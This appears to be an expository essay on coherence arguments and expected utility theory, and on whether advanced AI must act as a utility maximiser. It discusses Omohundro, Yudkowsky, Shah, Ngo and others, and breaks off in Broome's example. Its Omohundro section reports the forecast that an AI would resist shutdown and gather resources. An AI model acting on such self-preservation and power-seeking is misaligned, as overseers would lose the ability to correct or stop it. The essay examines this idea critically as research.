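# Coherence arguments, real agents and what it predicts to call something a utility maximiser

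## Coherence arguments, utility functions and testable claims

A coherence argument is an argument that an agent whose preferences break certain rules of consistency will suffer losses it could have avoided, and that capable agents will therefore come to obey those rules. Philosophers and economists have used such reasoning since the 1920s to defend expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. From about 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence also used it to predict that advanced AI systems, which nobody had yet built, would act as utility maximisers. The worth of that prediction depends on what "utility maximiser" means and on whether calling a system one rules out anything an observer could see.

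### Preferences, lotteries and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

An outcome is whatever an agent's preferences are about. It can be a state (the world at one moment), a history (the whole sequence of states and actions) or a coarser category, such as holding an apple. To have a preference is to rank one option above another. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, so a coin flip for an apple or a banana is a lottery, and so is an apple for certain. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

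EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Someone who watches a chess program play one game sees one history, but the program's policy also covers its replies to the moves its opponent could have made but didn't.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), connected preferences to utility functions by way of axioms. Modern textbooks usually give four:

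- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Some later critics doubt that a rational agent has to satisfy this axiom.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B keeps that preference when the same chance of some third thing, C, dilutes both. It prefers "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C".
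- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by a utility function.

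A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent likes apples best, bananas next and cherries least, and let an apple have utility 1 and a cherry utility 0. By continuity, the agent finds some gamble between an apple and a cherry exactly as good as a banana. If that gamble gives a 60 per cent chance of the apple, the banana has utility 0.6. Now suppose the agent is offered a coin flip between a banana and a cherry. By independence, the 60 per cent gamble can replace the banana without making the coin flip better or worse for the agent. The coin flip is therefore worth the same to the agent as a 30 per cent chance of an apple, and its expected utility is 0.3. Every lottery over the three fruits reduces in this way to a single chance of getting the apple, and the agent wants that chance to be as high as possible.

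The numbers do not measure pleasure or any other substance. Doubling them all, or adding a million to each, gives a function that fits the same choices equally well. The theorem also does not specify what the agent wants or how it chooses. It connects the axioms to a utility function but does not show that violating them leads to losses, so it takes a separate argument to give someone who rejects an axiom a reason to worry.

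### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and would pay one cent to swap any of these fruits for the one it prefers. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to assign a higher number to apples than to bananas, to bananas than to cherries, and to cherries than to apples.

The agent starts with a cherry. It pays a trader one cent to swap the cherry for a banana, then another cent to swap the banana for an apple. Because it prefers cherries to apples, it pays a third cent to swap the apple for the original cherry. It now has the fruit it began with and three cents less, so a hundred rounds would cost it three dollars.

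This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The alternative was to keep the cherry and the three cents. Any of the six strict rankings of the three fruits would have protected the agent, so this example gives no reason to prefer one fruit over another.

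Cyclic preferences produce a loss only if the agent cares about money, or about something money buys, and its preferences stay fixed while it trades. *Consistencies as meta-preferences* shows why the second condition matters, using a well-known version of the money pump in which the agent pays for taxis from San Francisco to Berkeley to San Jose and back to San Francisco. A person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose regularly pays for those trips and has no reason to regret it.

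Breaking the independence axiom also leads to a loss, though less obviously. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, works through a case adapted from the economist Maurice Allais. Most people choose a certain $1 million over a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but choose a 45 per cent chance of $5 million over a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If the utility of getting nothing is 0, the first choice requires u($1m) > 0.9 × u($5m). The second requires 0.45 × u($5m) > 0.5 × u($1m) or, doubling both sides, 0.9 × u($5m) > u($1m). No utility function over amounts of money satisfies both.

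Yudkowsky adds a switch and a coin to produce a loss. The switch starts at A, the certain $1 million, and can be moved to B, the 90 per cent chance of $5 million. The coin is flipped after one minute. If it lands heads, the person gets nothing, and if it lands tails, the person gets the option the switch selects. Before the flip, the person is choosing between a 50 per cent chance of $1 million and a 45 per cent chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and the person pays a second penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch at A would have saved two cents on tails and one on heads.

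### From avoidable losses to a forecast about AI

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that systems able to modify themselves will converge on an architecture that comes out of von Neumann's work on economics. In a lecture, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), he explained that he did not simply assume the axioms because a system that evolved in some complicated way may not obey any particular list of them. He thought it much stronger to argue that a system is worse off if it breaks them. He therefore recast the axioms as "vulnerabilities", which are ways of using up space, time, matter or free energy with no benefit by the system's own standards.

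He illustrated the point with a bird that mistook its reflection in a car's shiny bumper for a rival and flew at it for hours a day for a month. Evolution removes weaknesses only in situations that a species has met, and the bird's species had not evolved around shiny bumpers. Omohundro argued that a self-improving system would also look for and remove weaknesses that nothing had yet exposed, and that once it had none left, it would have to behave as a rational economic agent.

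Omohundro (2008) added that such systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In the lecture on that paper, published as Omohundro (2009) in *AGI-08 Talk*, he said that a system has an incentive to remove its irrationalities only where doing so does not take too many resources. He also said that it is critical for the system to represent its utility function explicitly and protect it from change. He then described the behaviour that made the argument famous. A chess machine would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while off, and would acquire resources, because they help with almost any goal.

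The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion. It concerns which choices are consistent with one another, and a system can make consistent choices without storing a utility function anywhere. *AI prediction case study 5* raises the more basic difficulty that even if every system that fails to maximise expected utility is exploitable, it does not follow directly that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser. For that to happen, some process has to detect the losses and respond to them.

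Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the risks of advanced AI, is more careful about what happens inside the agent. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* he imagines Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Robert's options include a $1 million liver transplant that saves one life and $10,000 of hygiene training for nurses that saves an expected hundred. Setting aside options too large for the budget, unless Robert's spending looks as if he puts one consistent price on a life, he could save more people with the same money. But Robert may never have thought of a price. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life, rejects everything above $600,000 and meets no option in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well.

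Yudkowsky then drops the assumption, made in Robert's case, that the agent wants only one thing, and uses fruit instead of lives as the example. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and ends with five apples and one orange. She has lost three apples and gained nothing, however much she values oranges. Consistent exchange rates would have prevented this. On Yudkowsky's account, a utility function is little more than a convenient unit for writing such rates down.

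He acknowledges that these demonstrations are "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist". He concludes that, by default and barring special cases, probabilities and expected utility are the obvious candidate for how an advanced machine intelligence would look, at least approximately, to humans who could not see it running in circles.

The most exact statement of the forecast is *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, the explanatory website for which Yudkowsky also wrote the 2017 essay. "Coherent" there means obeying the rules of probability as well as the axioms on preference. The claim applies to an agent under optimisation strong and general enough to reliably eliminate any behaviour that an easily computed alternative dominates. Other things being equal, "we do not think we can predict, in advance, any coherence violation" in what such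 an agent does.

The argument has three steps. First, violations of coherence correspond to visibly destructive behaviour, such as spending $150 on three taxi rides that end where they began. Second, strong and general optimisation, whether by the programmers, by training or by the agent's changes to itself, tends to remove such behaviour. Nobody has to be aiming at rationality for this to happen, as long as someone or something registers the wasted $150. Third, a violation simple enough for humans to foresee is also simple enough for the agent to find and remove.

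The claim is therefore about what human observers can predict. Perfect coherence would take more computation than any real agent can do, and Arbital gives an example of the kind of lapse that could remain. An agent might give a low probability when asked about a theorem, then a higher one when asked about the theorem together with a lemma that helps to prove it, because the agent can now see a way to the proof. A conjunction can never be more probable than one of its parts, so anyone comparing the two answers would see an inconsistency.

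The article also lists ways in which the forecast could fail:

- The optimisation that produces an agent might overlook some particular incoherence, though the agent's own self-modification would have to tolerate it as well.
- An incoherence that never costs the agent anything might not be worth even a little computing power to remove.
- Some mind designs may escape the argument altogether.
- There may be a method of decision better than expected utility that nobody has found.
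- Developers might obtain a powerful system by putting enormous computing power behind fixed algorithms and preventing it from improving itself, in which case it would be powerful without being "sufficiently optimized".

Because of such gaps, Arbital advises against letting a plan for safe AI development rest on the assumption that advanced agents will be coherent.

A shorter version of the argument circulates in the later debate. *There are no coherence theorems*, which criticises the first premise, sets it out as follows. The first premise is that theorems show that an agent which cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The second is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that such agents will be representable as maximising expected utility. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*,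 credits Omohundro and Yudkowsky with inspiring much the same argument, and takes its conclusion to be that we should expect artificial general intelligences to behave "as if" maximising expected utility. This version is easier to examine because a critic can see which premise to attack. However, it leaves out the human observer, who was the reason Arbital's claim could survive a good deal of hidden incoherence.

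### Beliefs and what they rule out

Yudkowsky had himself proposed a test that applies to this forecast. *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)* (Yudkowsky, 2007) begins with the old question of whether a tree that falls in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes because the air vibrates, and another says no because no brain processes any sound. Both expect the same recording from a device left beside the tree, and the same trace from an electroencephalograph, which records the brain's electrical activity, attached to any brain in the world. They disagree about what the word "sound" means, so no observation could settle the dispute.

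A second example shows that the test also allows beliefs about things people cannot sense. Someone stands on a tall building beside a clock and drops a bowling ball. Their beliefs that gravity accelerates falling objects at 9.8 metres per second per second and that the building is about 120 metres tall are not sensations, but together they imply a falling time of √(2 × 120 / 9.8), or about five seconds. If the second hand is at twelve when the ball drops, it should be at one when the crash comes. Neither belief yields this prediction alone. A utility function likewise yields no predictions about a system until someone specifies the outcomes, the system's options and what it believes about them.

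In the third example, a professor of English teaches that the author Wulky Wilkinsen is a "post-utopian" (the current text of the essay has "retropositional author") and that his books show this by their "alienated resublimation". When asked what alienated resublimation is, the professor can say only that it is typical of such authors. A student can learn both phrases and pass the quiz without knowing what to expect from the books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they connect to each other but not to any experience. Alchemists' belief that phlogiston caused fire had the same defect, since they fitted phlogiston to each fire afterwards and never used it to predict what a fire would do. Yudkowsky concludes that we should ask which experience a belief does not allow. A claim is anticipation-constraining if it rules out some possible observation.

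The test is close to Karl Popper's. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, and that a theory has more content the more it forbids. He wanted to distinguish science from everything else, and did not think non-science was meaningless or worthless. Yudkowsky applies his test to beliefs on any subject, and tells people to give up a factual belief that leads them to expect nothing in particular. His standard is looser in another respect, because a belief that only makes an observation less likely still changes what its holder expects.

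Both tests apply to the empirical claim that a particular system is a utility maximiser. They do not challenge the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which is a mathematical result and holds regardless of what anyone observes.

### Three claims under one name

People who call a system a utility maximiser may mean any of three things. The first is that the system is representable as a utility maximiser, which means it chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, whatever happens inside it. The second is that it is an explicit maximiser, which internally computes and compares the expected values of its options. The third is that it is goal-directed in the intuitive sense, steering towards particular results across varied circumstances. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021; primary author Katja Grace) lists behaving similarly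 across situations and accumulating resources as signs of goal-directedness.

None of the three guarantees the others. Robert can be represented as pricing lives, but he may not compute any price. Yudkowsky gives an example of the opposite case, a gambler who multiplies utilities by probabilities as the formula demands, but gives a coin a 60 per cent chance of heads and a 70 per cent chance of tails. Offered 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails in return for one apple, the gambler calculates 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 and accepts because 1.04 is more than 1. The gambler explicitly calculates expected utility but still follows a dominated strategy, because the trade exchanges one apple for 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands.

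Goal-directedness is also separable from the other two. People who make Allais's pair of choices are still trying to get rich, and most of them would go to some trouble to collect the money. AI Impacts mentions an agent that peacefully takes whichever option is labelled "A". Some utility function fits that agent, as one fits any policy, but nobody would describe it as pursuing anything, and there is no reason to expect it to resist being switched off.

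The forecast about AI switches between these meanings. The money pump and the theorem concern representability. Omohundro's remarks about storing and protecting a utility function concern explicit maximisers, and the chess machine that resists being switched off and gathers resources is goal-directed. Evidence that an agent is a utility maximiser in one sense supports the claim that it is one in another sense only if a further argument connects the two. To make such a connection, AI Impacts tentatively argues that inconsistent agents waste effort by working against themselves, so an agent that becomes more consistent will probably also become more effective at whatever it was already doing.

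Each meaning also needs its own test. A complete account of a system's workings that contained no comparison of expected values would refute the claim that it is an explicit maximiser. Goal-directedness can be tested by blocking the system's usual route or moving the target. If the system carries on with the same motions, it was not steering towards the target. Representability is harder to test because it depends on what counts as an outcome. If the outcomes are the fruit an agent holds and the cents in its pocket, the claim rules out the round of trades that costs three cents. If the outcomes may also include the order of the trades, the agent could have liked that order best, and the same trades would not refute the claim. This leaves open which observation, if any, would show that a system is not representable as a utility maximiser.

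## Why every behaviour maximises some utility function

If an outcome can include everything a system does, no observation could show that the system fails to maximise any utility function. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah shows how to construct, for any policy, a utility function that the policy maximises. He was arguing that we can't infer that an AI system has goals merely because it is intelligent.

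### Shah's construction

Let h be the history so far and a an action. The utility function is:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h
U(h, a) = 0 otherwise

The system's utility for the whole sequence is the sum of its scores. It scores 1 at each step where it follows the policy and 0 where it doesn't.

Take a world with two steps and two actions, L and R. The policy is to take L first and then R, whatever the first action was. The four possible sequences score as follows:

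| Sequence | First step | Second step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, then R | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| L, then L | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| R, then R | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R, then L | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only "L, then R" scores 2, so a system that maximises U does exactly what the policy does. If the system had taken R and then L, the same recipe would have produced a different function, in which "R, then L" scores highest. This small world has eight policies that always take the same action after the same history, and the recipe works for all eight.

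Knowing only that the system maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any of the four sequences. The table rules out three, but we have to know the policy to fill it in, so U adds nothing to what we could already predict from the policy.

The recipe works even for the fruit trader who pays three cents to end up with the original cherry. Suppose the trader's policy is to pay for every swap. The function then assigns 1 to each payment, so the full round scores 3 while keeping the cherry and the money scores 0, and by this measure the trader has lost nothing.

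Shah's function is for a policy that picks a single action after each history. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a version that also covers policies that choose at random, in a Markov decision process, where what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The reward is 0 for any action the policy sometimes takes in a given state, and −1 for any action it never takes there. The policy therefore always gets a total of 0, the highest possible. If L and R are the only actions and the policy tosses a coin between them in every state, both actions always get 0, so every policy is optimal.

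### Episodes that end early

Shah remarked that the construction was not new and linked to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which had used it to make a hopeful point about training AI systems with rewards. Let H be the set of histories in which the AI behaves as its users intend. If H is not empty, some reward function makes such behaviour optimal, for example one that rewards the AI every few steps if and only if its history is in H. The paper added that in practice people would still need to know whether a reward model could represent this function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly.

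One of that paper's authors commented on Shah's essay that Shah's version can fail where an episode can end. Suppose that L ends the episode, R always leads to three more steps, and the policy takes L immediately. The policy scores 1. A system that takes R scores 0 for that step, but it can then follow the policy at each of the three remaining steps and finish with 3. The policy therefore doesn't maximise the function built from it.

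One fix is to give the system 0 for ever after it first departs from the policy. L then scores 1 and R scores 0, however many steps follow. Shah accepted the point and explained that he had assumed episodes never end, in which case a departure can't add steps. Penalties also solve the problem. If following the policy earns 0 and departing from it earns −1, a longer episode can't raise the score. Every policy therefore still maximises some utility function, though not always the one Shah first wrote down.

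### Constant and degenerate rewards

An even simpler utility function assigns the same number to every outcome. Every action is then equally good, so whatever the system does is optimal. An agent indifferent among all lotteries also satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Its preferences are complete and transitive, and it can't violate independence or continuity because it never prefers one lottery to another.

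This is a practical problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from observed behaviour a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal. Engineers can use it to teach a machine a skill from demonstrations, and scientists can use it to find out what a natural system is optimising. Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the whole set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They identified the large size of this set, or "degeneracy", as a key issue.

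Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give their condition in matrix form. For every action a,

(Pₐ − P*)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≤ 0

R lists the reward in each state. P* gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed policy, and Pₐ gives them if the system takes action a in every state. I is the identity matrix, and γ discounts later rewards. (I − γP*)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the discounted reward the system can expect if it follows the policy from there. The condition is that replacing the policy's action with a never leads, on average, to more valuable states. If R is zero everywhere, every state has value zero and the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0 for every policy.

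Observing the system again doesn't rule out a constant reward. As *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, no single experiment can show that an agent's reward is not constant. A constant reward fits the result of every experiment, so it also fits all the results together. An observer could also wrongly infer a goal, because an agent that doesn't care what happens can behave in any way, including as if it had one.

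Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from worse policies. Researchers still need a rule like this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) studies learning from several imperfect demonstrators. The rewards that fit in that setting include one that is equal for every state and action, and a solver may return it, depending on how it breaks ties. The paper proposes penalising rewards that make undemonstrated actions look optimal, and preferring rewards on which the demonstrators do much better than a poor baseline, such as acting at random. These rules are reasonable if the demonstrators were trying to achieve something, but the rewards that fit their behaviour don't establish that they were.

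### The twitching robot

Shah's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Every behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function.
2. Some behaviour is not goal-directed.
3. Therefore, it does not follow from a system's maximising expected utility that it is goal-directed.

Grace (2021) notes that others made the observation in the first premise before Shah. Shah's example for the second premise is a robot that constantly twitches. In the comments, he settled on a robot whose motor controls are connected to a random number generator. The robot isn't trying to twitch. If someone holds its arm, it doesn't look for another way to move, and if it breaks down, it stops. It still maximises a utility function that gives 1 to each twitch at the moment it happens and, if the robot breaks, 1 to its breaking at exactly that moment.

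Another commenter supplied a utility function that gives a twitching robot no reason to guard its motors, even if doing so would let it twitch for longer. A twitch at step t is worth 1/3ᵗ, so all later twitches together are worth only half as much as the present one. As long as the robot can twitch at every step, skipping a twitch to secure later ones would always lower its total utility.

The co-author who raised the problem about endings also doubted that anyone could build an agent with a random action for every possible history, because the table of actions would be larger than the physical universe. With two actions and 300 steps, it would need about 10⁹⁰ entries. This objection does not apply to the twitching robot, which needs no table.

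A critic could also object that a twitching robot isn't intelligent. Shah replies that a system could contain an accurate model of the world, and of how to change it, without that model ever affecting what the system does. He agrees that nobody would build such a system, but points out that this argument relies on facts about the people who build AI, not on coherence.

The argument shows that we can't infer that a system has goals merely because its behaviour can be represented as maximising a utility function. This doesn't undermine Omohundro's argument, which, as Shah observes, begins by defining an artificial intelligence as a system with goals. A related worry, that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would cause a catastrophe, makes sense only if the function is wrong about something broad, such as whether people care that their experiences reflect reality. Shah imagines a function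 that assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe. The error in this function would lead only to a sore toe.

AI systems may still have goals. Shah expects an explicit maximiser to be goal-directed most of the time, since a utility function that a system stores must be fairly simple. He later wrote that people are likely to build goal-directed systems. He had also come to think that deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks with rewards, was more likely to produce powerful AI than he once believed, and this made him expect goal-directed systems more. He objects to treating the theorem as a reason to expect them.

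### What the theorem adds

In the comments on his essay, Shah describes the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as a way to compress a description of an agent's choices. N outcomes form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so listing an agent's choice from every pair of 100 outcomes takes 4,950 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 outcomes is enough. Lotteries make the number of possible choices infinite, so no list could cover them all, but if the agent satisfies the theorem's axioms, 100 numbers, one for each outcome, still describe every choice.

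In a deterministic world, an agent that knows exactly what will follow from each action has no lotteries to choose between. The axioms then require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. If the outcomes are whole histories, an observer can always meet that requirement by ranking the history the agent chose above those it didn't. Shah adds that someone who thinks advanced AI is dangerous should presumably think it would be dangerous in a deterministic world too. In that world the theorem provides only transitivity, which is little basis for predicting a catastrophe.

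Shah's trivial function does not compress the policy it is supposed to summarise. In the two-step world, the policy has three entries: the action at the start, the action after L and the action after R. U has six, because it needs a number for each of the two actions in each of those situations. In the earlier fruit example, one choice fixed the banana's utility, and that number could be used to predict choices about coin flips that the agent had not yet faced. This worked because bananas appear in many choices, whereas a complete history happens only once.

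Shah conceded to a critic that calling a system a maximiser isn't vacuous if one knows what it would do in other circumstances. He didn't think this saved the argument that coherence implies danger. The concession also holds only if the same outcome appears in more than one of the choices compared, because U already assigns scores to histories that never occur.

### Two attempts to keep a connection with goals

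Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, agreed that the theorem doesn't imply goal-directedness, but doubted that Yudkowsky had claimed it did. Kosoy read him as claiming that if an agent is goal-directed, it must be an expected utility maximiser. Yudkowsky's examples support this reading. Robert wants to save lives and Alice wants fruit before either of them chooses anything, and each ends up with less of what they wanted.

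Shah doesn't object to an argument that starts from an agent that cares about fairly simple things. But he says such an argument assumes the agent has goals, so it can't show that an AI will have them. He adds that, whatever Yudkowsky meant, readers understood him to be making the unconditional claim.

As Kosoy acknowledges, the conditional claim is also vacuous without further constraints. If every system maximises some utility function, every system with goals does too, so learning that a system has goals adds nothing. The claim gains content when the outcomes are limited to what the agent cares about. If lives saved are the only outcome, a maximiser in Robert's position would not buy the liver transplant while refusing the far cheaper training for nurses. If the outcome is the full history of his spending, some utility function permits that choice. Commenters under Shah's essay were still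 disputing in 2026 whether training an AI would impose such a limit on it.

Another reviewer wanted "coherence arguments" to include the observation that an agent won't hand over unlimited money for nothing, which does suggest it has some aim. Shah answered that this isn't a theorem. Someone might give all their money away because they trust the recipient to use it better or value the recipient's happiness.

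In a 2019 reply, Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's argument as technically sound but thought it overlooked a connection between utility maximisation and goal-directedness. He proposed that a system seems goal-directed to someone if that person can best predict it by modelling it as an expected utility maximiser. A chess program passes this test because, although one could work out its next move by hand from the source code, it is usually easier to ask what one would do to win. The twitching robot fails because a program that models the whole world and searches for the behaviour with the highest utility would be longer than one that prints "twitch" repeatedly, and would predict the robot no better. Fernandez compares the trivial utility function to the theory that the lady down the street is a witch and did it, which would explain anything.

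Under Fernandez's proposal, some systems are not utility maximisers, so the term has some content. Shah objected that if the proposal is used to argue that utility maximisers are dangerous, it implies that harmless systems are dangerous too. Many people without technical knowledge predict their laptop best by supposing that it wants something, but they have no reason to fear that it will take over the world. Fernandez replied that his definition should also cover mice, which aren't dangerous, and that the danger grows with the optimising power of the best model. This answers the objection about harmless systems, but whether a laptop counts as a utility maximiser still depends on how much its owner knows about computers. Another commenter pointed out that anyone applying the definition to a proposed AI would first have to work out how the AI behaves, and could then check directly whether it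 would deceive anyone.

Fernandez also expects that the best way for people to model most systems more intelligent than themselves will be as maximisers, or something close. The forecast about AI depends on this claim, but he left the argument for it to another post. Intelligence alone doesn't make the claim true. If a robot understood the whole world but only ever twitched, people less intelligent than the robot would still predict it best by expecting another twitch.

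## What counts as an outcome

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem starts from a set of outcomes, and whoever applies it chooses that set. The theorem holds equally well whether the outcomes are three fruits, states of the world or whole histories. Shah's construction only works if the outcomes are detailed enough to record every action.

Defenders of Yudkowsky point out that his examples specify the outcomes, which are lives saved for Robert and fruit for Alice. Shah accepts that Yudkowsky probably never had arbitrary histories in mind, but objects that limiting the outcomes is an assumption about the agent that doesn't follow from the theorem.

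### States and histories

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo looks for a definition of "outcome" that would make the forecast about AI precise. He starts with how the axioms differ from the forecast. The axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment, over outcomes only one of which can happen. They also assume that the agent knows all the probabilities. The choices are hypothetical, because nobody can watch an agent pick a lottery, receive the result and then go back and pick again. The forecast is about behaviour that people observe over time, in agents that have to guess at much of what is going on.

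Ngo treats the world as a Markov decision process in which each state is a snapshot of the entire universe. He considers two definitions of an outcome. Under the state definition, each state is an outcome, so one occurs at every step, and a coherent agent ranks the possible states without regard to what happened earlier. Under the history definition, an outcome is everything that happens from beginning to end, and the agent's preferences about the future can depend on the past in any way.

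Ngo's example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are states, the traveller prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose and San Francisco to Berkeley, a cycle that has cost $150. If outcomes are histories, the traveller may just prefer histories that contain a round trip. Yudkowsky uses a similar circle to illustrate incoherence, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky wasn't thinking of preferences over histories.

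The state definition excludes some ordinary aims. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year doesn't show whether the author has succeeded, because the records of earlier readers may have been lost or forged. Shah suggested to Ngo the case of a musician who wants to play a great song all the way through. Playing the last note with a false memory of having played the rest would not satisfy this musician. Ngo thinks the definition also fails for anyone who cares about keeping rules or acting virtuously as well as about results, which includes almost everybody. It also fails for Eric Drexler's proposal for safe AI, which relies on services that use a bounded amount of time and resources. A ranking of states can't express such a bound, because the bound limits how a system gets to a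 state.

Trying to save the author's aim by adding a perfect record of the past to each state would make the two definitions equivalent, because each state would then contain a whole history.

The history definition covers all these aims but, as Shah had shown, it excludes no behaviour. Ngo considered this a decisive objection to using the history definition in claims about how agents will appear. The alternative is the state definition, but no coherence theorem requires preferences to be about states. Anyone who predicts that advanced AI will be coherent about states therefore needs another argument, and Ngo knew of no compelling one.

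### Three ways out of any cycle of states

Even the state definition excludes very little, because any behaviour is consistent with finding all states equally good, just as it is with a constant reward. Ngo doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to most effects of its actions, and considers ruling out preferences with too many ties, but someone would then have to decide how many is too many. A commenter replied that ties for first place are rare, because if one drew an agent's rewards at random from a continuous range, the chance of two equally good best histories would be zero. But nobody draws an agent's rewards that way. An agent that cares only about apples, for example, is indifferent between any two histories with the same apples in them.

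Some set of beliefs can also justify any action, and an observer usually can't infer an agent's beliefs from its behaviour. A traveller who thought that somebody in Berkeley was giving away $1,000 had a good reason to go there, even if nobody was. The best Ngo can offer is to call an agent coherent if some preferences and some initial beliefs, updated correctly as evidence comes in, would make each of its actions look best to it at the time. But the observer sees only a limited number of actions, and some initial beliefs, however strange, will always fit them. If the traveller goes round ten times and never finds any money, perhaps the traveller was sure from the start that it would appear on the eleventh visit. Requiring the initial beliefs to be reasonable is an option, but people don't agree on which beliefs are reasonable.

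The last difficulty is that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is a little older and remembers the trip. The three choices were therefore never among the same three states, so they can't form a cycle. A difference in time alone is enough to prevent one. A utility function that favours San Jose at the first step, Berkeley at the second and San Francisco at the third, and repeats this pattern every three steps, fits a traveller who goes round for ever.

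In daily life people ignore such differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we suspect that they don't know what they want, even though only the second offer could leave them with both an ice cream and the memory of refusing one. Ngo points out that no axiom forbids an agent from caring enormously about that memory, or about the exact pattern of static on a television.

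The forecast has content only if it means that advanced AI will be coherent about states grouped by the features humans find important, given reasonable beliefs and not too much indifference. That claim could be tested, but none of its qualifications comes from the theorem. Ngo therefore prefers to drop formal coherence and talk about goal-directedness, which is openly a matter of judgement. In a note on his blog, he says he is no longer confident that his definitions are useful, but he stands by the broad thrust of the essay.

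### When the menu changes the option

Economists and philosophers had run into the same problem decades earlier, when they tried to say which human choices are inconsistent. A standard condition is that someone who picks an option from a menu should still pick it when other options are removed. Amartya Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

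One of his examples is a dinner guest who finds a single apple in the fruit basket. The guest would like it, but politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, the guest would have taken one. Judged only by the fruit taken, the guest chooses nothing over an apple when those are the only options, but an apple over nothing when there is a second apple. This breaks the standard condition, yet nobody would think the guest was confused.

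In another of Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and the person prefers going to staying at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person stays at home, because the menu provides information about the house. *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) explains the case by distinguishing tea in a house where people take cocaine from tea in a house where they presumably don't. Suppose the person gives tea in a drug-free house a utility of 1, staying at home 0.5 and tea in a cocaine house 0, and initially thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the house is drug-free. Going to tea then has an expected utility of 0.9. Once the acquaintance mentions cocaine, the person's beliefs about the house change and the expected utility of going falls to 0, although their preferences stay the same.

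The apple is harder to explain, because the guest learns nothing from the basket except how many apples are in it. Bossert and Suzumura handle it by adding a list of the options that norms forbid on each menu. The guest then has to choose the best of what the norms allow. If the list contains only "don't take the last apple", the theory still rules out some behaviour, such as taking an apple from a basket of two but refusing one from a basket of three, unless something else has changed. But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on which norms can go on the list, so an observer who wrote it afterwards could make any behaviour fit by forbidding everything the guest didn't choose.

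### Maurice's holiday

The philosopher John Broome asked how far this sort of rescue can go. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he describes Maurice, who prefers staying home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could be climbing. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him, not cowardly.

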